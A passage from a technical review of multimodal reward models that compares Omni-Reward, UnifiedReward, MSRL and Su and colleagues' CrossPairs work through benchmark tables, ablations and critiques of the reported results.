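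The joint model's main advantage is convenience, since a developer can use one model instead of two with no measurable loss of accuracy. The result is still useful because the conflict between judging beauty and judging facts could have made a shared model worse at both.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated pictures, because the joint model also learned from 74,000 text-only pairs that neither specialist had. Those pairs might have helped it judge answers about images while the generated pictures did some harm, with the two effects canceling out. A model trained on the text-only pairs and the answers about images, without the generated pictures, would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include one.

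### Tasks with no training data

The joint model outperformed the untrained model on all five tasks for which it had no training pairs. The specialists' scores give some idea of which data were responsible.

For 3D objects, the joint model's score clearly comes from the generation data. The generation specialist scores 77.27% without ties and the joint model 77.65%, a difference of one comparison. Judges see 3D objects as pictures, so the task is close to judging generated images.

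For answers about audio, the version trained on text-only data does almost as well as the joint model, scoring 74.55% without ties compared with 75.45%. Many of the criteria for written answers concern style or level of detail, which a judge can partly check from the text alone. The pattern is similar for answers about videos, where the text-only version scores 76.84%, the understanding specialist 77.89% and the joint model 79.47%. The joint model's lead over the specialist amounts to only six comparisons.

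Generated audio is the only task where joint training seems to have improved on separate training. The joint model scores 66.41% without ties, the understanding specialist 63.64% and the generation specialist 58.84%. Surprisingly, training on written answers helped more with generated sound than training on generated pictures. One possible reason is that the understanding specialist trained on more pairs with written criteria, 28,000 against 17,000. All the sound clips come from a single generator, so the result may not hold for other generators.

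Every kind of training data improved scores on image editing. Without ties, the untrained model scores 48.79%, the text-only version 59.90%, the understanding specialist 61.35%, and both the generation specialist and the joint model 65.70%. The differences among the trained versions could be chance, because only 207 comparisons have a winner, but all of them score well above the untrained model. Here too, learning to follow a criterion may matter more than any visual skill, since a joint model trained without the 69,000 pairs that have criteria scores 58.94%.

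Leaving out those pairs lowers accuracy most on written answers. Accuracy without ties falls from 85.79% to 62.30% on text-only answers and from 72.79% to 61.40% on answers about images, but rises slightly on generated images, from 67.12% to 68.03%. This may be because criteria for written answers often reverse the usual preference, for instance by asking for a short answer where people normally prefer a full one, while an image that is better overall tends to win on most criteria.

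### Why the untrained model is a poor baseline

The table seems to show large gains over the untrained model. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 20%, which corresponds to the rise in the average with ties from 46.67% to 65.36%. Without ties, the average rises 11.5 points, from 62.18% to 73.68%.

The difference arises because the trained and untrained models judge outputs differently. MiniCPM-o-2.6 has no scoring layer before training, so the researchers prompted it to write a critique of both outputs and then choose one or declare a tie. The trained versions give each output a number, and the researchers evaluated them at the tie threshold that worked best on the test itself, an advantage the untrained model didn't have.

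This matters a lot for generated audio, where only 15 of the 411 comparisons are ties. The untrained model was right 217 times when it had to pick a winner, but only 90 times when it could also declare a tie, presumably because it called far too many ties or failed to give a usable verdict. A scoring layer that made the same 217 correct choices would have scored at least 52.8% with ties allowed, compared with the untrained model's 21.90%. More than half of the apparent gain on this task therefore does not come from better judgment of sound.

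Training on answers about images or on text-only answers appears to help with generated videos when ties are included, but to hurt when they are excluded. After training on answers about images, accuracy goes from 39.70% to 48.77% with ties and from 61.16% to 54.94% without them. After training on text-only answers, it is 43.86% with ties and 49.79% without them.

The scores without ties are a better guide, but they still compare a model that writes critiques with one that outputs numbers. This affects the most worrying figures in the table, the generation specialist's scores on written answers. Its accuracy on answers about images is 10.7 points below the untrained model's, which looks like strong negative transfer. Training on pictures may have damaged the model's ability to judge text, or the ability may have survived without being reflected in the scores from the new scoring layer, which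 was trained only on pictures and videos. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by prompting the trained network to write a verdict through its original text output layer.

The trained versions are easier to compare with one another because they all have a scoring layer, the same base model and the same rule for ties. Their results show that generation data alone does not teach a model to judge written answers, and that adding generation data to a mix with plenty of written answers does no visible harm.

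Omni-RewardModel-R1 can be better compared with its base model because both write their verdicts in the same way. Without ties, its average rises from 67.39% to 69.71% after training. Its scores improve on generated images (65.53% to 71.20%) and answers about images (66.28% to 69.53%), but fall by two to three points on both video tasks. These changes are small, as one might expect from 10,000 training examples, and there are no specialist versions of this model to show which data caused them.

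### Do good judges of answers also judge pictures well?

Jin and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation between the tested judges' scores on each pair of tasks. This is 1 if the scores on the two tasks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Judges that do well on one kind of written answer usually do well on others. Performance on text-only answers correlates at 0.91 with performance on answers about images, and both correlate at 0.81 to 0.82 with performance on answers about videos. For generation, the paper describes the correlations as mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. Performance on generated images and 3D objects correlates at 0.85, and on videos and 3D objects at 0.76, but on images and videos at only 0.57.

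Correlations between the two groups are much lower. Omni-Reward shows them in a figure but does not discuss them in the text, although they are the part of the figure most relevant to a unified reward model.

| | Generated images | Generated videos | 3D objects | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only answers | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Answers about images | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
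| Answers about videos | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

At a correlation of 0.33, scores on answers about images account for only about a tenth of the variation in scores on generated images ($0.33^2 \approx 0.11$). This fits the training results, in which each specialist learned little that helped with the other's task.

The audio tasks do not follow the pattern. Answers about audio correlate more strongly with generated images (0.59) than with text-only answers (0.21). Generated audio correlates at 0.73 with text-only answers and at −0.20 with generated images. Only seven of the judges in the main results can process sound, so a few more models could easily change these values.

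Correlations between judges are also weaker evidence about transfer than the training experiment. Specialists such as PickScore, which score high on pictures and near chance on answers, lower the correlation between the groups simply because their developers trained them on one kind of data. General ability raises it, since a stronger VLM tends to be better at everything.

### UnifiedReward's results

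UnifiedReward averages 59.32% on the benchmark with ties, up from 42.07% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model it started from. Gemma-3 27B, a general VLM from Google with no special training as a judge, averages 65.12%. It is about four times as large as UnifiedReward, but size doesn't fully explain the gap, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 also beats UnifiedReward, with 61.28%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives accuracy without ties.

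| Task | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | UnifiedReward | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only answers | 66.67 | 68.58 | 88.25 |
| Answers about images | 57.67 | 59.77 | 75.58 |
| Answers about videos | 53.42 | 79.47 | 78.16 |
| Generated images | 51.93 | 68.93 | 68.48 |
| Generated videos | 51.72 | 79.83 | 71.03 |
| 3D objects | 43.94 | 68.56 | 73.86 |
| Edited images | 43.48 | 46.86 | 71.50 |

UnifiedReward is the best of the tested models on generated videos, and it judges answers about videos as well as Omni-RewardModel-BT does. On answers about images, it is only 2.1 points better than its base model, even though this task made up a fifth of its training data and it gained 30 points in macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench. A later version, UnifiedReward 1.5, scores higher, at 67.39%, but is still well below Gemma.

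The criteria are a likely cause of UnifiedReward's low scores on written answers. Its prompts use fixed standards for each task, so it was not trained to apply a standard that changes from one pair to the next. The version of Omni-RewardModel-BT trained without criteria had the same limitation, and it averages 58.33% with ties on the same seven tasks, close to UnifiedReward's 59.32%. UnifiedReward's low scores may therefore reflect difficulty with changing criteria more than a failure to understand images.

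On image editing, UnifiedReward scored 46.86%, no better than chance. It was trained on 69,000 examples of generated images but no edits, and that training did not transfer to editing. The generation specialist was trained on a similar number of generated images, also without edits, yet it reached 65.70%. It was also trained with criteria, and it scores each edited image separately, which may be easier than comparing two edits and an original at once.

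### Why joint training helped UnifiedReward more

UnifiedReward and Omni-Reward both trained on a mixture of generation and understanding data, but got different results. Training on both kinds of data instead of one raised UnifiedReward's scores by up to 11.4 points on VL-RewardBench and 8.6 on VideoGen-RewardBench. Omni-RewardBench is too small to detect a gain of one or two points, but it would probably have detected gains this large. The two studies' designs differ in several ways.

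| | UnifiedReward | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the verdict | Written text | Number from a scoring layer |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy | Bradley-Terry |
| Base model | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
| Criteria in the prompt | Fixed for each task | Specific to the pair in 22% of the data |
| Text-only answers | None | 74,000 |
| Answers about images | 50,000 | 161,000 |
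| Answers about videos | 51,000 | None |
| Generated images | 69,000 | 70,000 |
| Generated videos | 67,000 | 12,000 |

For answers about images, the most convincing explanation for the disagreement is the amount and variety of data. UnifiedReward took all 50,000 of its examples from LLaVA-Critic, while Omni-Reward's understanding specialist learned from 161,000 pairs drawn from three datasets. A specialist with that much suitable data has less to gain from other tasks. This doesn't explain the disagreement on generated images, where the two teams had almost the same amount of data. But UnifiedReward's gain from adding understanding data was also smallest there, at 3.3 points on a test with doubtful labels, so there may be little disagreement to explain.

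The base model probably matters too. Without ties, LLaVA-OneVision-7B averages 52.69% on seven of the benchmark's tasks, barely above chance, while MiniCPM-o-2.6 averages 62.15%. A model that starts near chance has to learn the basic skill of comparing two outputs, which almost any judging task could teach.

The form of the verdict could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same sentence for every pairwise verdict, whether the outputs were pictures or answers, so training on one task also teaches the model how to respond on another. A scoring layer scores one output at a time and has no such response format to learn, but it can still benefit from other kinds of data, as BaseReward's did from text-only preferences.

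Criteria might also have reduced the need to train on other tasks. A specialist trained on one kind of answer, judged by thousands of different standards, already gets some of the variety that UnifiedReward got only by mixing tasks. Testing this would require training the specialists without criteria too, but the researchers trained only the joint model that way.

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later reported a benefit from mixing understanding tasks. It trained a generative reward model on 41,000 pairs of written answers about images, videos and audio. The full mixture gave the best overall results, and removing any one of the three types lowered accuracy across the board. The model writes its verdicts, as UnifiedReward does, and had at most 17,000 pairs of any one type, so the result fits both the written-verdict and small-dataset explanations. It also fits the high correlations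 among understanding tasks in Omni-RewardBench. The training data contained no generated pictures, so the result doesn't show whether adding them would have helped.

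## MSRL: reward judgement learned from text and carried over to images and video

Labeled comparisons of answers to text-only questions are much easier to find than those involving images or video. One public collection, GRAM-R², has about a million text-only pairs, whereas UnifiedReward's developers had to combine eight datasets to reach 236,000 examples. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues, a different team from UnifiedReward's, published *MSRL* (multi-stage reinforcement learning), which uses text to make up for the shortage. Their reward model first learns to compare text-only answers, then adapts to images and video with about 39,000 labeled pairs.

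UnifiedReward's experiments left open whether training on several tasks teaches shared visual skills or simply gives practice at comparing outputs. MSRL also bears on this question, because its text-only pairs contain no images or video. If training on them improves judgments about images, the benefit can't come from visual practice.

### From text to captions to pictures

The researchers first fine-tuned InternVL3.5, an openly available family of VLMs, on 40,000 text-only comparisons with written reasons, which taught the models to reason before giving a verdict. They then ran GRPO on 400,000 pairs from GRAM-R², rewarding correct format and correct verdicts, as in UnifiedReward-Think. GRAM-R² also contains AI-written reasons, but they used only the labels because they had found that imitating reasons at scale generalized less well than reinforcement learning. They froze the vision encoder,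 so this stage changed only how the models handle language.

In the next stage, the model judges image and video tasks from text alone. MSRL takes 19,442 labeled pairs covering the same four tasks as UnifiedReward and replaces each image or video with a caption written by GPT-5.

The project's README, by Wang and colleagues, illustrates this with a prompt for a futuristic city street at night, with neon reflections after rain. One picture shows a rainy street with neon lights reflected on the ground, and the other shows a sunny village road with trees and bicycles. The model receives the prompt and a one-sentence caption for each picture, and has to choose the rainy street. This task closely resembles the text-only stage, where the README's example compares a specific answer about exercise and mental health with "Exercise is good."

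Before reasoning about the street, the model has to name the task, in this case image generation. A correct name earns a small extra reward:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{task}}$$

The format and accuracy rewards are each 0 or 1, and the task reward is 0 or 0.2. A response that names the task, follows the format and chooses the rainy street gets 2.2, while the same response with the wrong verdict gets 1.2. Naming the task is meant to help the model adjust its reasoning, since pictures and answers have to meet different standards.

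The researchers also mixed in one text-only pair for every five caption pairs to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. The benefit is doubtful. On a version of VL-RewardBench with captions in place of images, accuracy was 74.6% with no text-only pairs, 73.8% with equal amounts of both, and 75.5% with four caption pairs to each text-only pair. The result without text-only pairs is higher than the results for two of the four mixtures, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a clear degradation.

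The model then has to move from captions to pictures, which the researchers achieved by distillation, training one version of the model on the output of another. For the street example, the caption-reading version would judge the pair several times. The researchers take the majority verdict, discard responses that disagree with it or break the format, and keep the one in which the model is most confident. The version that sees the real pictures learns to write the captions $c$ followed by that response $o^*$, given the original input $s$:

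$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(c, o^* \mid s)$$

The verdict in $o^*$ comes from a majority vote rather than a human label, so the model learns the wrong verdict when the majority is wrong. GPT-5 writes the captions, so this step also trains the model to describe pictures the way a much stronger model does.

Finally, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO on 20,038 pairs with the real images and videos. Their supplement lists 8,000 pairs of answers about images, 5,139 of generated images, 2,343 of answers about videos and 4,556 of generated videos. At this stage, the model would see the two street pictures, name the task, write its own captions, compare the pictures and give a verdict. As before, the reward depends on the human or automatic label in the source dataset.

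Captions are probably a better substitute for pictures in understanding tasks than in generation tasks. If the prompt asks for a rainy neon street, a caption can easily show that a picture of a village road doesn't match. But if two pictures both showed the street and one had badly distorted buildings, their captions might be almost the same. The caption stage therefore teaches the model more about matching a prompt than about how a picture looks, and the model has to learn the rest from the roughly 10,000 generation pairs in the final stage.

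Writing captions first can also introduce errors into the reasoning. In one case in the supplement, the prompt is for a monk escorting a lost soul through a realm of shattered divine statues. The model captions one picture as two hooded figures walking through a canyon and the other as a ruined stone thoroughfare. It then prefers the second picture partly because it shows a ruined stone thoroughfare, as if that phrase came from the prompt rather than from its own caption. Wang and colleagues present the case as an example of precise judgment, and their commentary also attributes the phrase to the prompt.

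### Results with the same base model

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two ordinary reward models on the same image and video preferences, starting from the same InternVL3.5 model. One has a scoring layer, and the other writes only a verdict. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Test | 8B, scoring layer | 8B, verdict only | 8B, MSRL | 4B, verdict only | 4B, MSRL |
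|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 | 60.5 | 69.7 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| ShareGPTVideo | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| GenAI-Bench images | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 62.3 | 70.4 |
| GenAI-Bench videos | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 80.6 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 71.6 | 78.5 |

MSRL does better than both comparison models on every understanding and generation test, but the size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table.

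On VL-RewardBench, the 8B model's macro accuracy is 9.3 points higher than the verdict-only model's. Much of the gain comes from the 183 general pairs, where accuracy rises from 57.2% to 75.4%. Accuracy rises by 6.0 points on reasoning and 3.7 on hallucination. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each category, rises from 70.4% to 76.8%, or about 80 more correct verdicts out of 1,250.

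The 8B model's 13.1-point gain on GenAI-Bench videos, the largest in the table, is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. The 8B verdict-only model scores 68.3% there, well below the 4B verdict-only model's 75.9%. With MSRL, the two sizes score less than a point apart. On VideoGen-RewardBench, which has over twenty times as many video pairs, the 8B model gains only 1.9 points, though the 4B model gains 6.9.

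For generated images, the improvement is 5.5 points over the verdict-only model and 3.4 points over the scoring-layer model, the stronger of the two. The abstract by Wang and colleagues in the CVPR 2026 conference proceedings gives different headline figures, with a rise from 68.5% to 74.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 69.2% to 75.4% on GenAI-Bench. The VL-RewardBench gain is three points smaller there, and the GenAI-Bench gain is slightly larger.

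These comparisons keep the base model and the image and video preferences the same, but little else. MSRL also learned from 440,000 text-only examples, more than eleven times the number of its image and video pairs, and used GPT-5's captions. It went through reinforcement learning and reasons before judging, while the comparison models learned from labels alone. UnifiedReward-Think gained 5.7 points of macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from training to reason, without any text-only stage, so some of MSRL's gain could also come from training to reason.

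### What each stage contributed

To separate these influences, the researchers removed one part of the 8B model's training at a time and tested each resulting model on VL-RewardBench.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only model | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text-only stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
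| Without caption training | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the final image and video stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The text-only stage matters most. Removing it lowers macro accuracy by 7.1 points, leaving MSRL only 2.2 points ahead of training on labels alone. The remaining stages still include reasoning, reinforcement learning and GPT-5's captions, so those additions can't by themselves explain most of MSRL's gain on this test.

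But removing the text-only stage also removed the 40,000 examples that taught the model to reason in the right format. *R1-Reward* reports that reinforcement learning gave poor and unstable results when its developers skipped a similar step. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore reflect a bad start to the later training rather than the loss of the 400,000 text-only preference pairs. Testing a version trained with the 40,000 examples but without the 400,000 pairs would separate the two effects.

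Without the final stage, the model scores 3.3 points lower but still beats the verdict-only model by 6.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model acquires most of its ability to judge in the earlier stages. But those stages also use image and video preferences. The caption pairs carry labels that people or AI models gave after comparing outputs for image and video tasks, and distillation uses the real pictures. The result suggests that a model needs less reinforcement learning on images than one might expect, but it doesn't suggest that a model could do without labeled preferences from visual tasks.

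The researchers tested all of these versions only on judging answers about images. They did not report the same comparison on GenAI-Bench or VideoGen-RewardBench, so it is unknown how much the text-only stage contributes to judging generated images and videos. The 5.5-point gain on generated images could come mainly from the text-only pairs, or from reasoning and captions.

### Larger models and more text

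Wang and colleagues repeated the training on models with 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the amount of text-only data. On VL-RewardBench, MSRL outperformed both kinds of comparison model at every size. The final stage worked well with 5,000 image and video pairs instead of 20,000, which suggests that more labeled visual data helps less once a model has learned to judge text.

The gain over the verdict-only model is about the same at 4B and 8B, so these results don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models benefit even more from text. The gain is 9.2 points at 4B and 9.3 at 8B on VL-RewardBench, 4.6 and 4.3 on Multimodal RewardBench, and an average of about 6.4 at both sizes on the other four tests. Any advantage of size would have to appear at 1B or 14B, and the scaling experiment, like the experiment that removed stages, used only a test of understanding.

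At a given size, MSRL's accuracy also rises if it judges each pair 16 times and takes the majority verdict. For the 8B model, this adds 1.6 points on VL-RewardBench and 1.9 on VideoGen-RewardBench, but only 0.2 on generated images. Gaining a point or two this way takes a lot of compute, because each of the 16 responses includes captions and a full comparison.

### A shared skill of judging

The text-only stage gives the best evidence so far that judging is partly a general skill. The model trained on pairs with no visual content while its vision encoder was frozen, and became better at judging answers about images. It may have learned to compare two answers point by point, to detect unsupported statements, or to stop favoring the longer answer. BaseReward's improvement from text-only preferences is further evidence of a general skill, but its developers changed much less of the training.

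That skill may not extend to generated images. In Omni-Reward's tests, judges' accuracy on text-only answers correlated closely with their accuracy on answers about images, but not with their accuracy on generated images or videos. A model trained on text-only answers alone scored at chance on generated videos. Text-only training is directly relevant to judging answers about photos because those answers are also written, but it can't teach a model what people find attractive in a picture. MSRL carefully tests the easier transfer, to written answers about images and video, but doesn't isolate the harder transfer to generated images and video from other factors.

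UnifiedReward reaches similar accuracy without a text-only stage, but it was trained on about six times as many image and video examples as MSRL. Wang and colleagues report that the version of UnifiedReward they built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 75.4% on VL-RewardBench, 76.0% on GenAI-Bench images and 82.5% on GenAI-Bench videos. MSRL's 8B model scores 75.9%, 75.7% and 81.4% on the same tests. The base models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that text-only preferences can replace a large amount of labeled visual data.

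### Unified models on Multimodal RewardBench

Multimodal RewardBench is a useful outside test of how well unified models judge written answers, because neither UnifiedReward paper reports results on it. The table gives the scores listed in *MSRL*. The last column is the average of the other four, and "general and reasoning" combines correctness, preference, mathematics and coding.

| Model | Knowledge | Safety | Short questions | General and reasoning | Average |
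|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, no reward training | 66.5 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 62.6 | 75.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 58.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 56.4 | 62.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 63.4 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| R1-Reward, as printed | 74.9 | 99.6 | 86.5 | 58.8 | 80.0 |
| MSRL, 8B | 72.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.5 |

UnifiedReward does poorly here. It scores 62.1%, close to the 61.6% reported in *Learning What Matters* and below a general VLM not trained as a judge. That VLM is newer than UnifiedReward's base model, which may explain much of the difference. Reasoning improves UnifiedReward-Think's score by 10.4 points, mostly through gains on safety and short questions.

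MSRL's 80.5% is also less impressive given that InternVL3.5-8B already scored 75.8%, so the full MSRL training added 4.7 points. Ordinary training on image and video preferences raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by just 0.4 points, to 76.2%, although it raised accuracy on generated images from 56.7% to 70.2%.

The printed table almost certainly understates the score of R1-Reward, which judges only written answers, and so places MSRL narrowly ahead of it. The table gives R1-Reward 58.8% on the four general and reasoning parts, but *R1-Reward* reports 77.5%, 74.0%, 83.1% and 79.6%, which average 78.6%. Correcting this raises R1-Reward's overall average from 80.0% to 84.9%, over four points ahead of MSRL. *R1-Reward* also reports an overall accuracy of 82.2%, which is averaged differently but is still higher than the printed 80.0%.

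R1-Reward, the specialist, is the strongest of these reward models on written answers. It had about 200,000 labeled pairs of written answers to learn from, including nearly 10,000 about safety, which may help explain its 99.6% in that category. MSRL had about 13,000 pairs of answers about images, counting those with captions. It came within a few points of R1-Reward despite having much less labeled data of this kind, but its results don't show that a unified model judges written answers better than a specialist.

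The VL-RewardBench table in *MSRL* mistakenly understates the model's lead over UnifiedReward, which should be 9.3 points rather than 5.1. The table gives UnifiedReward an average of 70.8% and cites the UnifiedReward-Think paper, but Wang and colleagues report 66.6% there. The hallucination and reasoning figures listed for UnifiedReward match those for UnifiedReward-Think with its reasoning turned off, so they were probably copied from the wrong row.

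## How preference training on generated images weakens visual understanding

Omni-Reward's generation specialist judged written answers worse than the untrained model did, but it also had a new scoring layer, so it is unclear how much of the drop was real damage. Su and colleagues at Stanford University tested more directly what a VLM loses when it learns people's preferences between pictures. In two runs, each with a different small VLM, accuracy at reading pictures fell by about seven points. They also found a kind of training data that restored most of the lost accuracy.

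### One picture, two captions

A reward model for images normally compares two pictures made from one prompt. It may pick the right one because that picture looks better, regardless of what either contains. Su and colleagues instead kept the picture the same and compared two captions, one correct and one wrong. The model is right if it scores the picture higher with the correct caption, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

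Some of the questions are about position. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) introduces What'sUp, a benchmark of photos showing household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. Suppose the mug is on the left, and a reward model gives the photo 2.4 with the caption "a mug to the left of a table" and 2.1 with "a mug to the right of a table". The model has chosen correctly, by 0.3. If it took off a full point because the photo was badly lit, both scores would fall equally and the choice would be the same. Guessing the usual arrangement doesn't help, because the photos show the same objects in all four positions.

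The full set has eight tests, covering composition (which objects are present and which attributes belong to them), position and counting. The older image models PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward do badly on it, averaging between 63.8% and 68.5%. On both tests of position they score between 48.9% and 52.0%, which is about chance.

### HPSv3 before and after preference training

HPSv3 should do better, because it replaces HPSv2's CLIP network with a complete VLM. Its developers collected 1.17 million comparisons, with 9 to 19 annotators for each newly labeled pair, and trained every parameter of the model. They also changed the Bradley-Terry loss to allow for unreliable labels. HPSv3 gives each picture a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the predicted probability is an average over the possible scores:

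$$P(a \succ b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(r_a - r_b)\right], \quad r_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_a, s_a), \; r_b \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_b, s_b)$$

If the means are one point apart and there is no spread, the probability is 0.73, as in the basic model. With a spread of 2 on each score, it falls to about 0.62, so the model can treat a pair as nearly even. According to *HPSv3*, this change raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's test set from 70.6% to 72.8% and changed accuracy on three other test sets by less than a percentage point.

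Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as its base model. They asked the base model whether the picture was a good image of the caption and used the probability of "Yes" as its score. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | What differs between the captions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Arrangement of the same things | 83.4 | 66.9 |
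| SugarCrepe, add | An extra object or attribute | 98.3 | 79.9 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | A different object or attribute | 95.4 | 78.2 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | Attributes exchanged between objects | 95.7 | 72.1 |
| CVBench, relation | Position | 89.2 | 79.1 |
| What'sUp | Position | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| CVBench, count | Number of objects | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| CountBench | Number of objects | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Average of the eight | | 89.4 | 76.5 |
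| ImageReward test set | None (human choices between pictures) | 56.6 | 66.8 |

HPSv3 is about 10 points better at predicting human preferences and about 13 points worse at visual understanding. The largest gap is on swapped attributes, where HPSv3 scores 72.1%, also below the much smaller ImageReward at 83.9%. Counting declines least, falling on one test and rising slightly on the other.

The 13-point gap probably doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to be the wrong base model. The *HPSv3* paper and the training settings on its model card both name the older Qwen2-VL-7B, though the card's metadata lists a Qwen2.5 model, which may explain the confusion. Some of the gap could therefore come from improvements between the two Qwen versions. Training on a sample of ImageReward's pairs also contributed to HPSv3's gain on preferences.

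Su and colleagues' own training runs avoid this problem. They trained Qwen3-2B, a VLM with about 2 billion parameters, on 120,000 of ImageReward's preference pairs. Its accuracy on preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its visual understanding score fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. For SmolVLM2, a VLM of similar size from a different developer, the same score fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Seven points is a safer estimate of the loss than 13, although HPSv3 was trained on over ten times as many pairs and could have lost more.

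### Why pairs of pictures teach a shortcut

Su and colleagues blame the form of the data. For example, a prompt might ask for a mug to the left of a table. One picture is sharp and has the mug on the left, while the other is blurred and has it on the right. People choose the sharp picture, but a model can predict that choice by detecting blur alone, so it doesn't need to learn to check where the mug is.

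The same point can be put in terms of scores. Let $b(x)$ be the average score of picture $x$ over all prompts, which reflects its general appeal, and let $m(x, c)$ be the part that depends on how well it fits prompt $c$. For a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected picture $x_l$, the difference that the Bradley-Terry loss tries to increase is

$$r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c) = \left[b(x_w) - b(x_l)\right] + \left[m(x_w, c) - m(x_l, c)\right]$$

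Preference training can teach a reward model to favor images that look appealing or images that place objects correctly on the left and right. If appeal is easier to learn, the model will rely on it wherever the more appealing image also has the correct placement. Adding more pairs of this kind would not fix the problem, which is consistent with HPSv3's weak results despite its large dataset.

The decomposition shows that a shortcut is possible, but not why a model would lose an ability it already had. That happens only if training changes the network in ways that interfere with the ability, or if the new scoring layer doesn't use it.

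### Remedies that fell short

If training overwrites earlier skills, changing the network less should help. Su and colleagues normally trained only the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language model and kept the vision encoder frozen. They also tried training only the last four layers, and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. These versions kept slightly more visual understanding but predicted preferences less well, and none came close to the untrained model's visual understanding.

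Merging is another common remedy. It averages the weights of the original and trained networks:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

In other settings, a value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 can combine the strengths of both networks. Here, the fully trained network ($\lambda = 1$) predicted preferences best, and the merged networks' visual understanding was worse than the average of the two networks being merged.

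The most successful of these attempts dropped the scoring layer and trained the model's "Yes" probability directly, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the probabilities for the two pictures. Visual understanding declined only mildly, but accuracy on preferences was two points lower than with a scoring layer. This may be partly because two probabilities can differ by at most 1, which limits the model's confidence in any predicted human choice to about 73%, whereas a scoring layer has no such limit.

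Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) got better results from a similar method in *RewardDance*. They trained image generators with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and had people rate how well the images matched their prompts. Using the probability of "yes" instead of a scoring layer raised the match score from 70.8 to 71.6 for one generator and from 80.7 to 81.0 for another. Their reward model was larger, and an extra loss taught it to answer "yes" for preferred images and "no" for rejected ones. These scores measure the generators' output, so they don't contradict the lower preference accuracy that Su and colleagues found.

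Some of the ability missing in the seven-point loss may still be in the network, but the new scoring layer may not have learned to use it. The untrained models answered through their "Yes" probability, while the preference-trained ones used the scoring layer. When the "Yes" experiment kept the output the same, most of the loss disappeared. Two other findings fit this explanation. Visual understanding was worse early in training than later, as expected from a layer that starts with random weights. Merging also did especially badly when the merged network was close to the original, which differs from the network the scoring layer was trained on.

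The loss of visual understanding affects anyone who uses the scoring layer, whatever causes it. But if much of the loss comes from that layer, a judge that writes out its verdicts, as UnifiedReward does, might lose less from preference training on generated images.

### CrossPairs

The remedy that worked was to train on the same kind of pair that the tests use. Su and colleagues call these CrossPairs. Each has one picture $x$, a correct caption $c_w$ and a wrong caption $c_l$, so the picture's appeal cancels out:

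$$r(x, c_w) - r(x, c_l) = m(x, c_w) - m(x, c_l)$$

The model can lower its loss on such a pair only by responding to the captions. In principle, it could still learn that some captions, such as one that puts a house under water, are implausible with any picture. Testing on the What'sUp photos guards against this.

CrossPairs need no new pictures or human labels. The researchers made 37,444 of them by altering correct captions from five existing datasets. They changed a count by one, reversed a spatial relation such as left and right, or swapped colors and other attributes, turning "a black mug with red liquid" into "a red mug with black liquid". They then added the 120,000 pairs from ImageReward, so CrossPairs made up about a quarter of the data.

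The table shows the effect on Qwen3-2B, again in percent. The last column gives UnifiedReward's scores, which the researchers report in an appendix.

| Test | No reward training | Preferences only | Preferences and CrossPairs | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| SugarCrepe, add | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 88.9 |
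| SugarCrepe, swap | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 85.0 |
| CVBench, relation | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| What'sUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| CVBench, count | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 59.5 |
| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 71.8 |
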